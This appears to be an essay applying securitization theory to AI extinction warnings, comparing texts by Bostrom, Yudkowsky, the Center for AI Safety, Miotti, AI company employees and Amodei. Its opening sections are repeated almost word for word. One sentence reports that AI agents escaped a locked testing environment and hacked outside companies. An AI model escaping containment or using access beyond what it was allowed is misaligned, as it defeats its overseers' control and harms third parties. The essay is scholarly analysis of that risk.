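# Securitization theory and the claim that AI threatens human survival

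## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is an international relations theory about how people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival, and what governments can then do that they could not do before. A group of scholars in Copenhagen developed it around the end of the Cold War, with Eastern Europe, migration and pollution in mind. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because extinction warnings, which claim that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, are now common. The best-known example is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Most of the argument over such warnings is about whether they are true, but some scholars study their political effects. They ask whether the warnings move decisions about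 AI out of open debate and toward secrecy and emergency powers, who gains authority if so, and whether ordinary lawmaking would serve better.

### An argument about one word

Through the 1980s, researchers dissatisfied with their field's focus on military threats proposed widening the meaning of "security" to include poverty, the environment, human rights and other problems. Ole Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that they still held two old assumptions, that security exists in the world before anyone speaks about it and that more of it is always better. His example was the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had based their concept of security on the human needs for survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver replied that everyone has such needs and almost anything can harm them, so this definition makes every problem a potential security problem,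 and the word no longer distinguishes security problems from others.

Wæver instead started from the way states and strategists already used the word "security." They used it for a field centered on war, which an issue enters when it could end the state's existence as a sovereign unit. Such an issue has to come before every other, because failure would "alter the premises for all other questions." A government that has lost its independence, for example, no longer has a say over taxes or schools. Wæver took from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, the idea that this sort of contest has its own grammar. Entering a war is a political decision, but afterwards each side is under pressure to use everything it has. This structure doesn't require soldiers, so a government can repeat it over trade, culture or migration.

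On Wæver's account, the claim that an issue is a matter of security is what puts it into the field of security. A state representative who makes that claim about a development also claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver concluded that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so," and added that self-serving use of this power is hard to avoid. He quoted Hobbes's *Leviathan* for the same logic, that the sovereign responsible for peace also judges what endangers it and may do whatever he thinks necessary to preserve it.

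Wæver's colleague Barry Buzan had meanwhile argued that threats arise in political, economic, societal and environmental life as well as in military affairs. With Jaap de Wilde, they combined these ideas in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of what scholars now call the Copenhagen School. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Stephane Baele and Thomson treat the book as the first full statement of the theory, after a 1989 working paper and Wæver's 1995 chapter. It differs from the 1995 version in ways that matter for AI. In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state. He was willing to add only society, whose survival he understood as the survival of its identity, and he found the term "global security" unclear. The 1998 book accepts that a speaker may present many more things as under threat. It also requires that somebody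 accept the speaker's claim, whereas the 1995 chapter relied almost entirely on the declaration by elites.

### The parts of a securitization

The referent object is the thing that the speaker says is in danger and that has, or seems to have, a legitimate claim to survive. Traditionally it was the state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an encyclopedia-style entry, lists the others that the 1998 book allows: an ideology or form of government in politics, an industry or a whole economy, a nation or religious community, and in the environmental sector anything from the planet's climate to a single species. The meaning of "survival" therefore depends on the referent object. A nation can lose its identity while all its members stay alive. Human extinction is an unusual case because survival there has its plain biological meaning.

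The securitizing actor is the person or body that makes the claim. The 1998 book's list includes political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups. Anyone may make such a claim, but not everyone has the power to act on the danger. Juha Vuori, a scholar who has applied the theory to China, argued in 2008 that people outside official authority often use the language of survival only to get an issue onto the agenda of those who do have power. A scientist who warns a legislature is in this position. Wæver observed in 1995 that institutions and groups speak in the name of society, which never speaks itself, and that their legitimacy can be judged only afterwards. The same must hold for humanity, which has even fewer institutions. Lene Hansen, who works within the Copenhagen tradition, has objected that a theory built on speech overlooks people whose danger keeps them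 from speaking about it, such as women at risk of honor killings.

To succeed, a securitizing claim needs certain people to accept it, and the theory calls these people the audience. In a democracy the obvious audience is the public, but it may equally be a parliament, a general staff or a body of experts. Scholars still dispute how to identify the audience and how to tell whether it has agreed.

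The audience accepts a case for exceptional measures, which are actions outside the normal rules of politics. The 1998 book's examples include secrecy, conscription and limits on rights that a state otherwise treats as inviolable. The use of force is the classic example. The measures, and how far they depart from the rules, vary with the threat.

The last role is the functional actor, someone who significantly affects decisions about the issue without being either the thing under threat or the one who raises the alarm. The 1998 book's military examples include mercenary companies, defense bureaucracies and the arms industry, and its environmental example is a firm whose activity damages an ecosystem. This is the loosest of the roles, and *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, an article devoted to it, reports an email in which Buzan said he and his co-authors had pulled the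 term "out of the air." On a close reading, most actors given the label fit another role in the theory: the arms firm asks for a securitization, the army carries one out, and the polluter is the source of the danger. This leaves functional actors with the power to contest a securitization, and the article proposes keeping the term for people who endorse or oppose emergency treatment on behalf of others, whereas an audience does so on its own behalf. Scholars who write critically about securitization would then be functional actors too. This matters for AI, where critics of extinction warnings are often academics with a stake in how the debate goes.

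### From a claim to an emergency

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed every public issue on a scale from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. An issue is non-politicized if the state does not deal with it and there is little public debate about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy and calls for government decisions and money. An issue is securitized when people treat it as a threat to survival that justifies actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure. The scale does not measure importance. Most governments spend far more on pensions and hospitals than on most threats, and they argue about pensions and hospitals through budgets, elections and courts. The same issue can also sit at different points in different countries; the Soviet Union securitized culture and the Netherlands did not. Issues can move in either direction. Desecuritization is the move from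 emergency treatment back to ordinary bargaining, and Wæver generally thinks it the better direction.

A claim that something threatens survival and needs exceptional measures is a securitizing move, but according to the 1998 book, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such." Acceptance need not come from free discussion, since order rests on coercion as well as consent, but the three scholars held that nobody can simply impose a securitization and that there is always some need to argue for it. A speech therefore remains only a move if nobody heeds it, or if a million people applaud it but are no readier to see the rules broken.

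The 1998 book is unclear about how much must happen before a move counts as a success. One passage requires only that the claim gain enough resonance to create a platform from which a government could justify emergency measures, so an issue may be securitized even if no one has yet done anything unusual about it. Another passage sets a much higher bar, listing the components of a successful securitization as existential threats, emergency action and effects on relations between units (mostly states) that come from breaking free of rules. Thierry Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call the criteria vague in their literature review, *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016). They also doubt one proposed repair, treating a change of policy as the sign of success, because policies change by degrees. I expect most disagreements over whether AI has been securitized to come from different views of what counts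 as success.

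## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is an account, from the field of international relations, of how people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival and what governments can then do that they could not do before. A group of scholars in Copenhagen developed it around the end of the Cold War, with Eastern Europe, migration and pollution in mind. It bears on artificial intelligence because extinction warnings, public claims that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, are now common. The best-known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. Most of the argument over these warnings is about whether they are true, but some scholars ask whether they move decisions about AI out of open debate and toward secrecy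 and emergency powers, who gains authority if they do, and whether ordinary lawmaking would serve better.

### An argument about one word

During the 1980s, researchers dissatisfied with security studies' focus on the military proposed widening the meaning of "security" to include poverty, the environment, human rights and other problems. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver argued that they still assumed, as traditional scholars had, that security is a condition that exists before anyone speaks about it and that more of it is always better. His example was the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had based their concept of security on the human needs for survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver objected that everyone has these needs and almost anything can harm them, so this definition makes every problem a potential security problem and the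 word no longer distinguishes security problems from others.

Wæver instead started from the way states and strategists already used the word "security." In their usage it belongs to a field centered on war, and an issue enters that field when it could end the state's existence as a sovereign unit. Such an issue has to come before every other, because failure would "alter the premises for all other questions." A government that has lost its independence, for example, can no longer decide on taxes or schools. Wæver took from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, the idea that such a contest has its own grammar. Entering a war is a political decision, but afterwards each side is under pressure to use everything it has. This structure doesn't require soldiers, so a government can repeat it over trade, culture or migration.

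On Wæver's account, an issue becomes a matter of security by being called one. A state representative who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver concluded that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so," and added that self-serving use of this power is hard to avoid. He quoted Hobbes's *Leviathan* for the same logic, by which the sovereign responsible for peace also judges what endangers it and may do whatever he thinks necessary to preserve it.

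Wæver's colleague Barry Buzan had argued that threats arise in political, economic, societal and environmental life as well as in military affairs. He, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde combined these ideas in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, treats the book as the first full statement of the theory, after a 1989 working paper and Wæver's 1995 chapter. The book differs from the 1995 chapter in two ways that matter for AI. In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state. The only addition he accepted was society, whose survival he understood as the survival of its identity, and he found the term "global security" unclear. The 1998 book allows speakers to present many more things as under threat. It also requires that someone accept the declaration of a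 threat, whereas the 1995 chapter relied almost entirely on elites making it.

### The parts of a securitization

The referent object is the thing that the speaker claims is in danger, and it must have a legitimate claim to survival. Traditionally it was the state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an encyclopedia-style entry, lists the others that the 1998 book allows: an ideology or form of government in politics, an industry or a whole economy, a nation or religious community, and in the environmental sector anything from the planet's climate to a single species. "Survival" can therefore mean more than staying alive, since a nation can lose its identity while all its members live. Human extinction is unusual because survival there has its plain biological meaning.

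The securitizing actor is the person or body that makes the claim. The 1998 book's list includes political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups. Anyone may make such a claim, but not everyone has the power to act against the danger. Juha Vuori, who has applied the theory to China, argued in 2008 that people outside official authority can use the language of survival to push an issue onto the agenda of those who do have power. A scientist who warns a legislature is in this position. Wæver observed in 1995 that it is always institutions or groups that speak in society's name, and that one can tell only afterwards how much legitimacy they had. The same must hold for humanity, which has even fewer institutions. Lene Hansen, who works within the Copenhagen tradition, has raised the concern that a theory built on speech overlooks people who cannot safely speak of their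 danger, such as women at risk of honor killings.

A claim succeeds only if its audience accepts it. In a democracy the most obvious audience is the public, but it may equally be a parliament or a body of experts. Scholars still dispute how to identify the audience and how to tell whether it has accepted the claim.

The audience accepts a case for exceptional measures, which are actions outside the normal rules of politics. The 1998 book's examples include secrecy, conscription and limits on rights that a state otherwise treats as inviolable. The classic example is the use of force.

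The last role is the functional actor, someone who significantly affects decisions about the issue but is neither the thing under threat nor the one who raises the alarm on its behalf. It is the loosest of the categories. The 1998 book's military examples include mercenary companies, defense bureaucracies and the arms industry, and its environmental example is a firm whose activity affects an ecosystem. The article *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* reports that Buzan said in an email that the term had come "out of the air." On a close reading, most of the actors given the label have some other role in the theory. The arms firm asks for a securitization, the army carries one out, and the polluter is the source of the danger. This leaves functional actors with the power to contest. The article proposes keeping the term for people who endorse or oppose emergency treatment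 on behalf of others, whereas an audience does so on its own behalf. Scholars who write critically about securitization would then be functional actors too, including academics who criticize extinction warnings about AI.

### From a claim to an emergency

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed every public issue on a scale from non-politicized through politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and there is little public debate about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy and requires government decisions and money. People treat a securitized issue as a threat to survival that justifies actions outside the normal bounds of political procedure. The scale does not measure importance. Governments spend enormous sums on pensions and hospitals, but they argue about them through normal politics, in budgets, elections and courts. An issue's position can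 also differ between countries. In one of their examples, the Soviet Union securitized culture and the Netherlands did not. Issues can move in either direction along the scale. Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary bargaining, and Wæver generally thinks this is the better direction.

A claim that something threatens survival and needs exceptional measures is only a securitizing move. In the 1998 book's words, "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such." Acceptance need not come from free discussion, since order rests on coercion as well as consent, but the three scholars held that nobody can simply impose a securitization and that some argument is always needed. A speech that nobody heeds is therefore only a move, as is one that a million people applaud without becoming readier to see the rules broken.

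The theory is unclear about how much has to happen before a move counts as a success. One passage of the 1998 book requires only that the claim gain enough resonance to create a platform from which a government could justify emergency measures. By that standard, a securitization can be complete before anyone has done anything unusual. Another passage sets a much higher bar, listing the components of a successful securitization as existential threats, emergency action and effects on relations between states or similar units that come from breaking free of rules. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka call the criteria for acceptance vague in their literature review, *‘Securitization’ revisited* (2016). They also doubt the proposal to treat a change of policy as the sign of success, because policies change by degrees. Two observers can therefore agree on the facts of a government's response to AI and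 still disagree about whether a securitization has taken place.

A move can also fail, and for Wæver the possibility of failure is part of its meaning, because a speaker who invokes survival raises the stakes and puts authority at risk. His main example is Eastern Europe, where for decades the communist regimes could treat almost any unwelcome development as a danger to the system and act against it, in the last resort with help from Soviet tanks. After earlier crises the party sacrificed its leader, and a new one rallied the elite by calling for the restoration of order. In 1989 nobody wanted to make that call. The economies were doing badly and the regimes had long lacked legitimacy, but he argues that the new factor was the loss of support within their own elites, who had to carry out the appeal to security and no longer responded to it.

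The 1998 book also describes conditions that make success more likely. The claim has to follow a plot with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out if people act in time. A speaker who announces certain doom and offers no remedy does not fit this plot, and neither does one who describes a serious harm that the referent object would survive. The speaker also needs standing with the audience. A defense minister has some by virtue of the office, and others may earn it through expertise or reputation. People are also easier to persuade of a danger if the speaker can point to things they already regard as threatening, such as tanks or polluted water. A claim that meets all these conditions may still fail to persuade the audience.

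### Terrorism after September 2001

The American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 has all of these parts. Before then, terrorism was a politicized issue in the United States, with its own laws, budgets and agencies, and the government mostly handled it as a crime. Federal prosecutors, for example, tried the 1993 World Trade Center bombers in an ordinary court in New York. On September 11, al-Qaeda, an Islamist network, killed nearly 3,000 people. Nine days later President George W. Bush, the securitizing actor, told Congress that enemies of freedom had committed an act of war. The referent object was the United States and also civilization, since he called the struggle "civilization's fight" in the same speech.

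The claim met the conditions about as well as any could. It had an enemy, a danger of worse to come and a remedy. The speaker was commander in chief, and millions had watched the towers fall on television. Congress, part of the audience, had already agreed. On September 14, with one dissenting vote across both chambers, it had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force," wording close to Wæver's formula about whatever means are necessary. Bush's Gallup approval rating reached 90 percent later that month.

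Exceptional measures followed. In October 2001 the National Security Agency began intercepting communications of people in the United States without warrants, a program that stayed secret until the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005. In January 2002 the government began holding prisoners without trial at Guantánamo Bay. The Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers in October 2001, is harder to classify. Much of it was new, but Congress passed it as a statute and courts could review it, so a reader who counts a measure as exceptional only if it breaks rules would include Guantánamo but not the Patriot Act.

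Airlines and makers of screening equipment were functional actors here because they affected what the government did without declaring the threat themselves. So was the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal organization in New York that sued on behalf of the prisoners at Guantánamo. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that those prisoners could challenge their detention in ordinary federal courts. The ruling returned one part of the issue to normal politics but left most of the rest outside it.

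### Austin and Schmitt

The idea that a claim can be an act comes from J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher whose lectures appeared in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. When a person says "I do" at a wedding or names a ship, the words bring about the marriage or give the ship its name rather than describe anything. Such utterances are neither true nor false, but they succeed only if the right person says the right thing in the right setting. The conditions for a successful securitizing move are modeled on this.

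Austin distinguished the content of an utterance (its locutionary side) from what the speaker does in saying it (illocutionary) and its effects on listeners (perlocutionary). When a minister says that foreign agents threaten the nation's survival, the content is a statement about those agents. In making it, the minister claims special powers, an act that Wæver described in his 1989 paper as partly a threat and partly a kind of promise. Presumably the minister is threatening whoever is behind the danger and promising to protect those exposed to it. The effects might be fear, consent or ridicule.

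Theorists have not settled whether securitization succeeds through the act itself or through its effects. Buzan and Wæver later defined it as a successful speech act that constructs a shared understanding, a definition Stritzel (2007) quotes in his critique of the theory. The two parts of this definition are in tension, because a speech act such as a wedding vow takes effect without persuading the guests, while a claim about national survival has to persuade somebody.

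Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, is the usual source for the idea of the exception, an emergency in which a state suspends its own law to survive. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens by claiming that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. No constitution can list such emergencies in advance, so for Schmitt everything depends on who has the power to decide that one exists. Baele and Thomson trace the connection to securitization theory through Jef Huysmans, who in 1998 read the step from normal politics to security in Schmitt's terms. Critical Legal Thinking calls the theory an inverted and critical take on Schmitt's doctrine. This description is accurate, since Schmitt admired the decision and was impatient with parliamentary debate, whereas the Copenhagen scholars describe the same suspension of rules mostly with regret. Their theory also requires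 an audience, while Schmitt's sovereign does not have to convince anyone.

### Why the reality of the threat stays open

Securitization theory does not settle whether a threat is real, because it builds on Austin's account of speech acts. A securitizing move includes factual claims, such as that an enemy has missiles, and these are true or false. But treating the missiles as grounds for emergency powers is a decision, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false. Wæver calls the use of the security label a political choice.

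A securitization can succeed even when the threat is not real. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but inspectors found no such stockpile after the 2003 invasion. Serious dangers can also go unsecuritized. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compared an average of 5,312 deaths a year from terrorism worldwide, between 1994 and 2004, with about 150,000 a year from road traffic in 56 countries. Governments manage road deaths through speed limits and insurance, without calls to suspend the constitution. The comparison is weaker than it seems as a criticism of counter-terrorism, because a ten-year average is a poor guide to a danger whose worst case would be far larger than anything in the record. This limitation also applies to the danger described in warnings of human extinction from AI.

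Wæver also had a practical reason for not judging whether a threat is real, which he gave in discussing migration. An analyst who asks whether people are right to fear immigrants must either tell them they are mistaken or help to confirm the threat. Studying how the claim works and what follows from it avoids both. But this leaves the theory no help to someone who wants to know when an emergency is warranted, and some critics think the climate crisis warrants one. Likewise, people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who find the idea absurd can both use the theory to analyze what the warnings do, but not to settle who is right.

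### Routine, scale and risk

The Copenhagen model leads its users to look for a dramatic moment in which an audience accepts a speech and a rule is broken. Didier Bigo, a French political sociologist, and the other scholars of the Paris School instead study the daily work of police forces, border guards and intelligence services. They draw on Pierre Bourdieu's sociology and Michel Foucault's writing about how governments manage populations. Baele and Thomson give examples of the practices this approach examines: fences at borders, links between security databases and other databases, the settings in which professionals meet, and new specialist institutions. Such practices put security measures into effect without any securitizing move, and over time they teach the public to see the people they target as dangerous. In the terrorism case, this approach would focus less on Bush's speech than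 on the airport watch lists, to which officials routinely add names.

For AI, this means that the absence of an emergency does not show that normal politics is intact. But if the wider view counts every database as security, it comes close to the all-inclusive concept that Wæver set out to avoid. Balzacq accepted some of that risk in 2011 by proposing a definition of securitization that requires only a "customised policy" against a threat. *'Securitization' revisited*, which he co-wrote, also treats the Paris School as part of a broader debate about what makes something a security problem, and warns against taking the labels of schools too seriously.

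The Copenhagen scholars had expected most securitization to happen between states and similar groups, which easily come to see one another as threats, and had thought it hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world. Buzan and Wæver reconsidered this view in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). A macrosecuritization has the same parts as any other securitization, but it operates on a scale above the state and gathers many smaller securitizations under one large claim. The Cold War did this for forty years, and the war on terror did it for a while, as when Russia presented its war in Chechnya as part of the same struggle.

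The referent object of a macrosecuritization may be humanity itself, as in warnings of nuclear war. The notes to the 2009 article cite the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock and Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*. A claim on this scale can also change how people see particular things and places. Kristensen and Mortensgaard's *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet* describes how the planetary threat of climate change shapes the way people perceive one body of ice as a threat, both locally and far away. The difficulty about the audience remains, because humanity has no parliament that could accept the claim and no army that could act on it. States have to respond instead, and they have rivals. National securitization, in which the state is the referent object and the threat is usually a foreign competitor, is always an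 easier claim for them to make.

Climate change also lay behind riskification, a concept Olaf Corry introduced in *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012). Wæver had already noticed in 1995 that environmental harm fits the security model badly, because that model developed around contests between wills and pollution is generally unintended. Corry separates securitization from riskification by the kind of cause the speaker names. In securitization, the speaker names a direct threat, which will do harm unless somebody stops it, and the fitting response is to block or defeat it, if necessary by breaking rules. In riskification, the speaker names the conditions that make harm possible, and the fitting response is a lasting program of precaution that makes the referent object less vulnerable and better able to govern itself. After 2001, for example, the United States bombed al-Qaeda's camps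 in response to a direct threat. It also required airlines to reinforce cockpit doors, which changed a condition that had made the hijackings possible and so guarded against any future hijacker.

The distinction between securitization and riskification is useful for AI because the same sentence about extinction can be either, and the remedy the speaker proposes is often the only clue. Riskification still differs from normal politics, since the stakes may be as high as in securitization and the program as intrusive. It also has no end point, because a government can never declare victory over a risk as it can over an enemy, when it can give back its emergency powers, even if it seldom hurries to do so.

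## Do AI extinction warnings fit the definition?

By definition, a securitizing move claims that something threatens survival and demands exceptional measures in response. An extinction warning makes the claim, but the best-known warnings about AI differ widely in what they demand. Six texts published between 2019 and 2026 cover most of the range. The parts of a securitization suggest five questions about each text: who is speaking, what they say is in danger, what endangers it, what they want done, and whose agreement they need.

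Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the earliest of the six, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in 2019. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* for TIME. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement with an *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, in the online magazine Persuasion. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier," which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic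 and one of the letter's signers, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September.

| Text | Who speaks | What is in danger | What endangers it | What they want done | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2019 | A philosopher | Civilization | Any invention that destroys by default the civilization that makes it | If the hypothesis is true, far stronger preventive policing, surveillance and global governance | Policymakers, by implication |
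| TIME article, March 2023 | Yudkowsky | Every human being and all biological life | Superhuman AI | A worldwide ban on large training runs, backed by airstrikes | A coalition of nuclear-armed states |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Scientists, company heads and others | Humanity | AI, with no mechanism given | Nothing specific; a "global priority" | The public, according to the organizers |
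| Persuasion article, June 2026 | Miotti | Humanity and American national security | Superintelligence and the race to build it | A ban in American law and by treaty, with sanctions on outsiders | The United States, then other governments |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Human understanding and control of AI | Automated AI research under competitive pressure | Tools for slowing development later, if necessary | The United States government |
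| "We Must Pace the Frontier," September 2026 | Amodei | Nothing named in its three steps | AI that speeds up its own development | Outside evaluators inside companies, and coordination on pace | Other AI companies, then governments |

### Speakers and stakes

Yudkowsky made the most complete claim. He wrote in TIME that if anybody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every member of the human species and all biological life to die shortly afterwards. He called this the obvious outcome, not a remote chance. His argument has every part of the plot that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described. In his account, the existential threat is extinction, and the point of no return is the first superintelligence, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake and try again. The way out is to stop before building it.

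Bostrom set his threshold lower than extinction. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He considered a version of the hypothesis about extinction and permanent ruin, but used the lower bar because he wanted to know how bad the default would have to be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He thought even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept a large increase in it if that were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a region. Unlike most speakers, Bostrom starts from the measure and asks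 what threat would justify it. His opening examples are home-made germs and a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery, but a dangerous AI system would also fit his definition.

Miotti named two referent objects, humanity and the nation. He warned of human extinction but also called superintelligence an unprecedented national security threat, able to overpower any government's security forces. The second claim gives American officials a reason to act that they already recognize, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on AI and the national interest. But a reader may accept only that claim and conclude that the United States should build superintelligence first. Miotti tried to prevent this by arguing that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including that country, to build it.

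The employees' letter does not mention extinction. Its signers wrote that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed" and that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, called this soft-pedaling. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of AI systems breaking into other companies while signers privately meant something much worse. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a more explicit letter would have lost important signatures. Some signers were much blunter individually. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate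 to slow down." But a classification of the letter has to rest on the text its signers jointly endorsed, which makes no claim about survival.

The company heads and employees in the table are unusual securitizing actors because they are building the thing they warn about, as if the polluter in the 1998 book's environmental example had raised the alarm. Their knowledge of the technology gives the warning some authority, but their position also gives listeners a reason to ask what they want. By one count that Mowshowitz reprinted, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the evening of its release. The signers could also point to a recent event. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped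 a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

### Airstrikes, surveillance and audits

Most of what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023 could go into an ordinary treaty. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most powerful models. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and set a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years, with no exceptions for militaries. But if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster, he wanted member countries to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted them to treat preventing extinction by AI as a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to accept some risk of such an exchange.

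He later corrected people who had read this as a call for nuclear strikes, explaining that the strike would be conventional and that the nuclear risk lay in how the other country might retaliate. But in the same addendum to the TIME article, he agreed that it is "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory, since most international agreements bind only the states that sign them. This concession is what matters for securitization theory. The precedent he offered was Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. That strike is poor evidence that such attacks are normal, because the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it.

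In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, one reader objected that attacking any country that builds a large cluster, whether or not it has signed the treaty, goes well beyond enforcement. Another replied that a state which stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and flagrantly disregarded it might also face retaliation, possibly including military force. The second reader may be right about what governments would do. But the United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, and Yudkowsky's proposal requires neither.

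*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) gives his fuller defense and calls for a treaty to gather the chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. He argues that all law ultimately rests on force, and that law differs from banditry because people can predict the force and avoid it. This is a good answer to those who accused him of inciting private violence, which he rejects as both wrong and useless, since stopping one company or researcher would leave the rest of the industry running. It is a weaker answer to the charge of securitization, because the exceptional measures in the theory are nearly always a state's own acts. Still, publishing the rule in advance and applying it to everyone would make the force more like law, and a Security Council resolution would bring the strike inside the existing rules.

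Bostrom's measures reach further into daily life than Yudkowsky's. In what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot watch their territory closely enough to stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He wrote that a general ability to survive dangerous inventions that people could make at home would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance," which in some scenarios would have to be in place before anyone had made the invention. The Next Web (2019) listed his four possible remedies: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance.

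The paper is more cautious than this list suggests. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only that it gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance, which other considerations could outweigh. He also saw a problem with the audience. In his story of the easy nuclear bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the dangerous knowledge. A government that banned the research could not explain its reasons in detail either. So when the danger is a piece of information, the public cannot judge the case for the measure, and an audience of officials has to accept it in secret.

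The remaining speakers asked for much less. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate a treaty that members can verify. He believes verification is possible because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch firm builds the machines needed to make them, and satellites can see the data centers. He listed export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as measures against countries outside the treaty, and described them as existing tools of statecraft. He did not explain what members should do if a country built superintelligence anyway, the case for which Yudkowsky wanted airstrikes.

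The employees asked the United States to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the request, added that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes, and that for these to work, the companies need to disclose more about how they train and use their models.

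Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for the others. All of this is within normal politics, although competition law may restrict what rivals can agree about pace. Amodei's complaint about slow political institutions in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), comes closer to an argument for exceptional measures. He compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. Governments have often used the slowness of parliaments to justify emergency powers, but Amodei was urging faster legislation.

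The signers of the one-sentence statement proposed no specific measure. They wanted governments to treat preventing such an extinction as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks," such as pandemics and nuclear war. In Wæver's account, a security issue takes priority over all others, but "alongside" makes AI one of several priorities. The examples also leave unclear whether the statement calls for exceptional measures, because governments have responded to pandemics with both vaccination programs and stay-at-home orders, and to nuclear weapons with both public treaties and extreme secrecy.

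### Whose agreement they need

Yudkowsky wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition of nuclear-armed states could act even if Russia refused. He did not expect any government to adopt the proposal. A securitizing move does not need an audience's acceptance to count as a move, so his pessimism matters only to whether the move succeeds.

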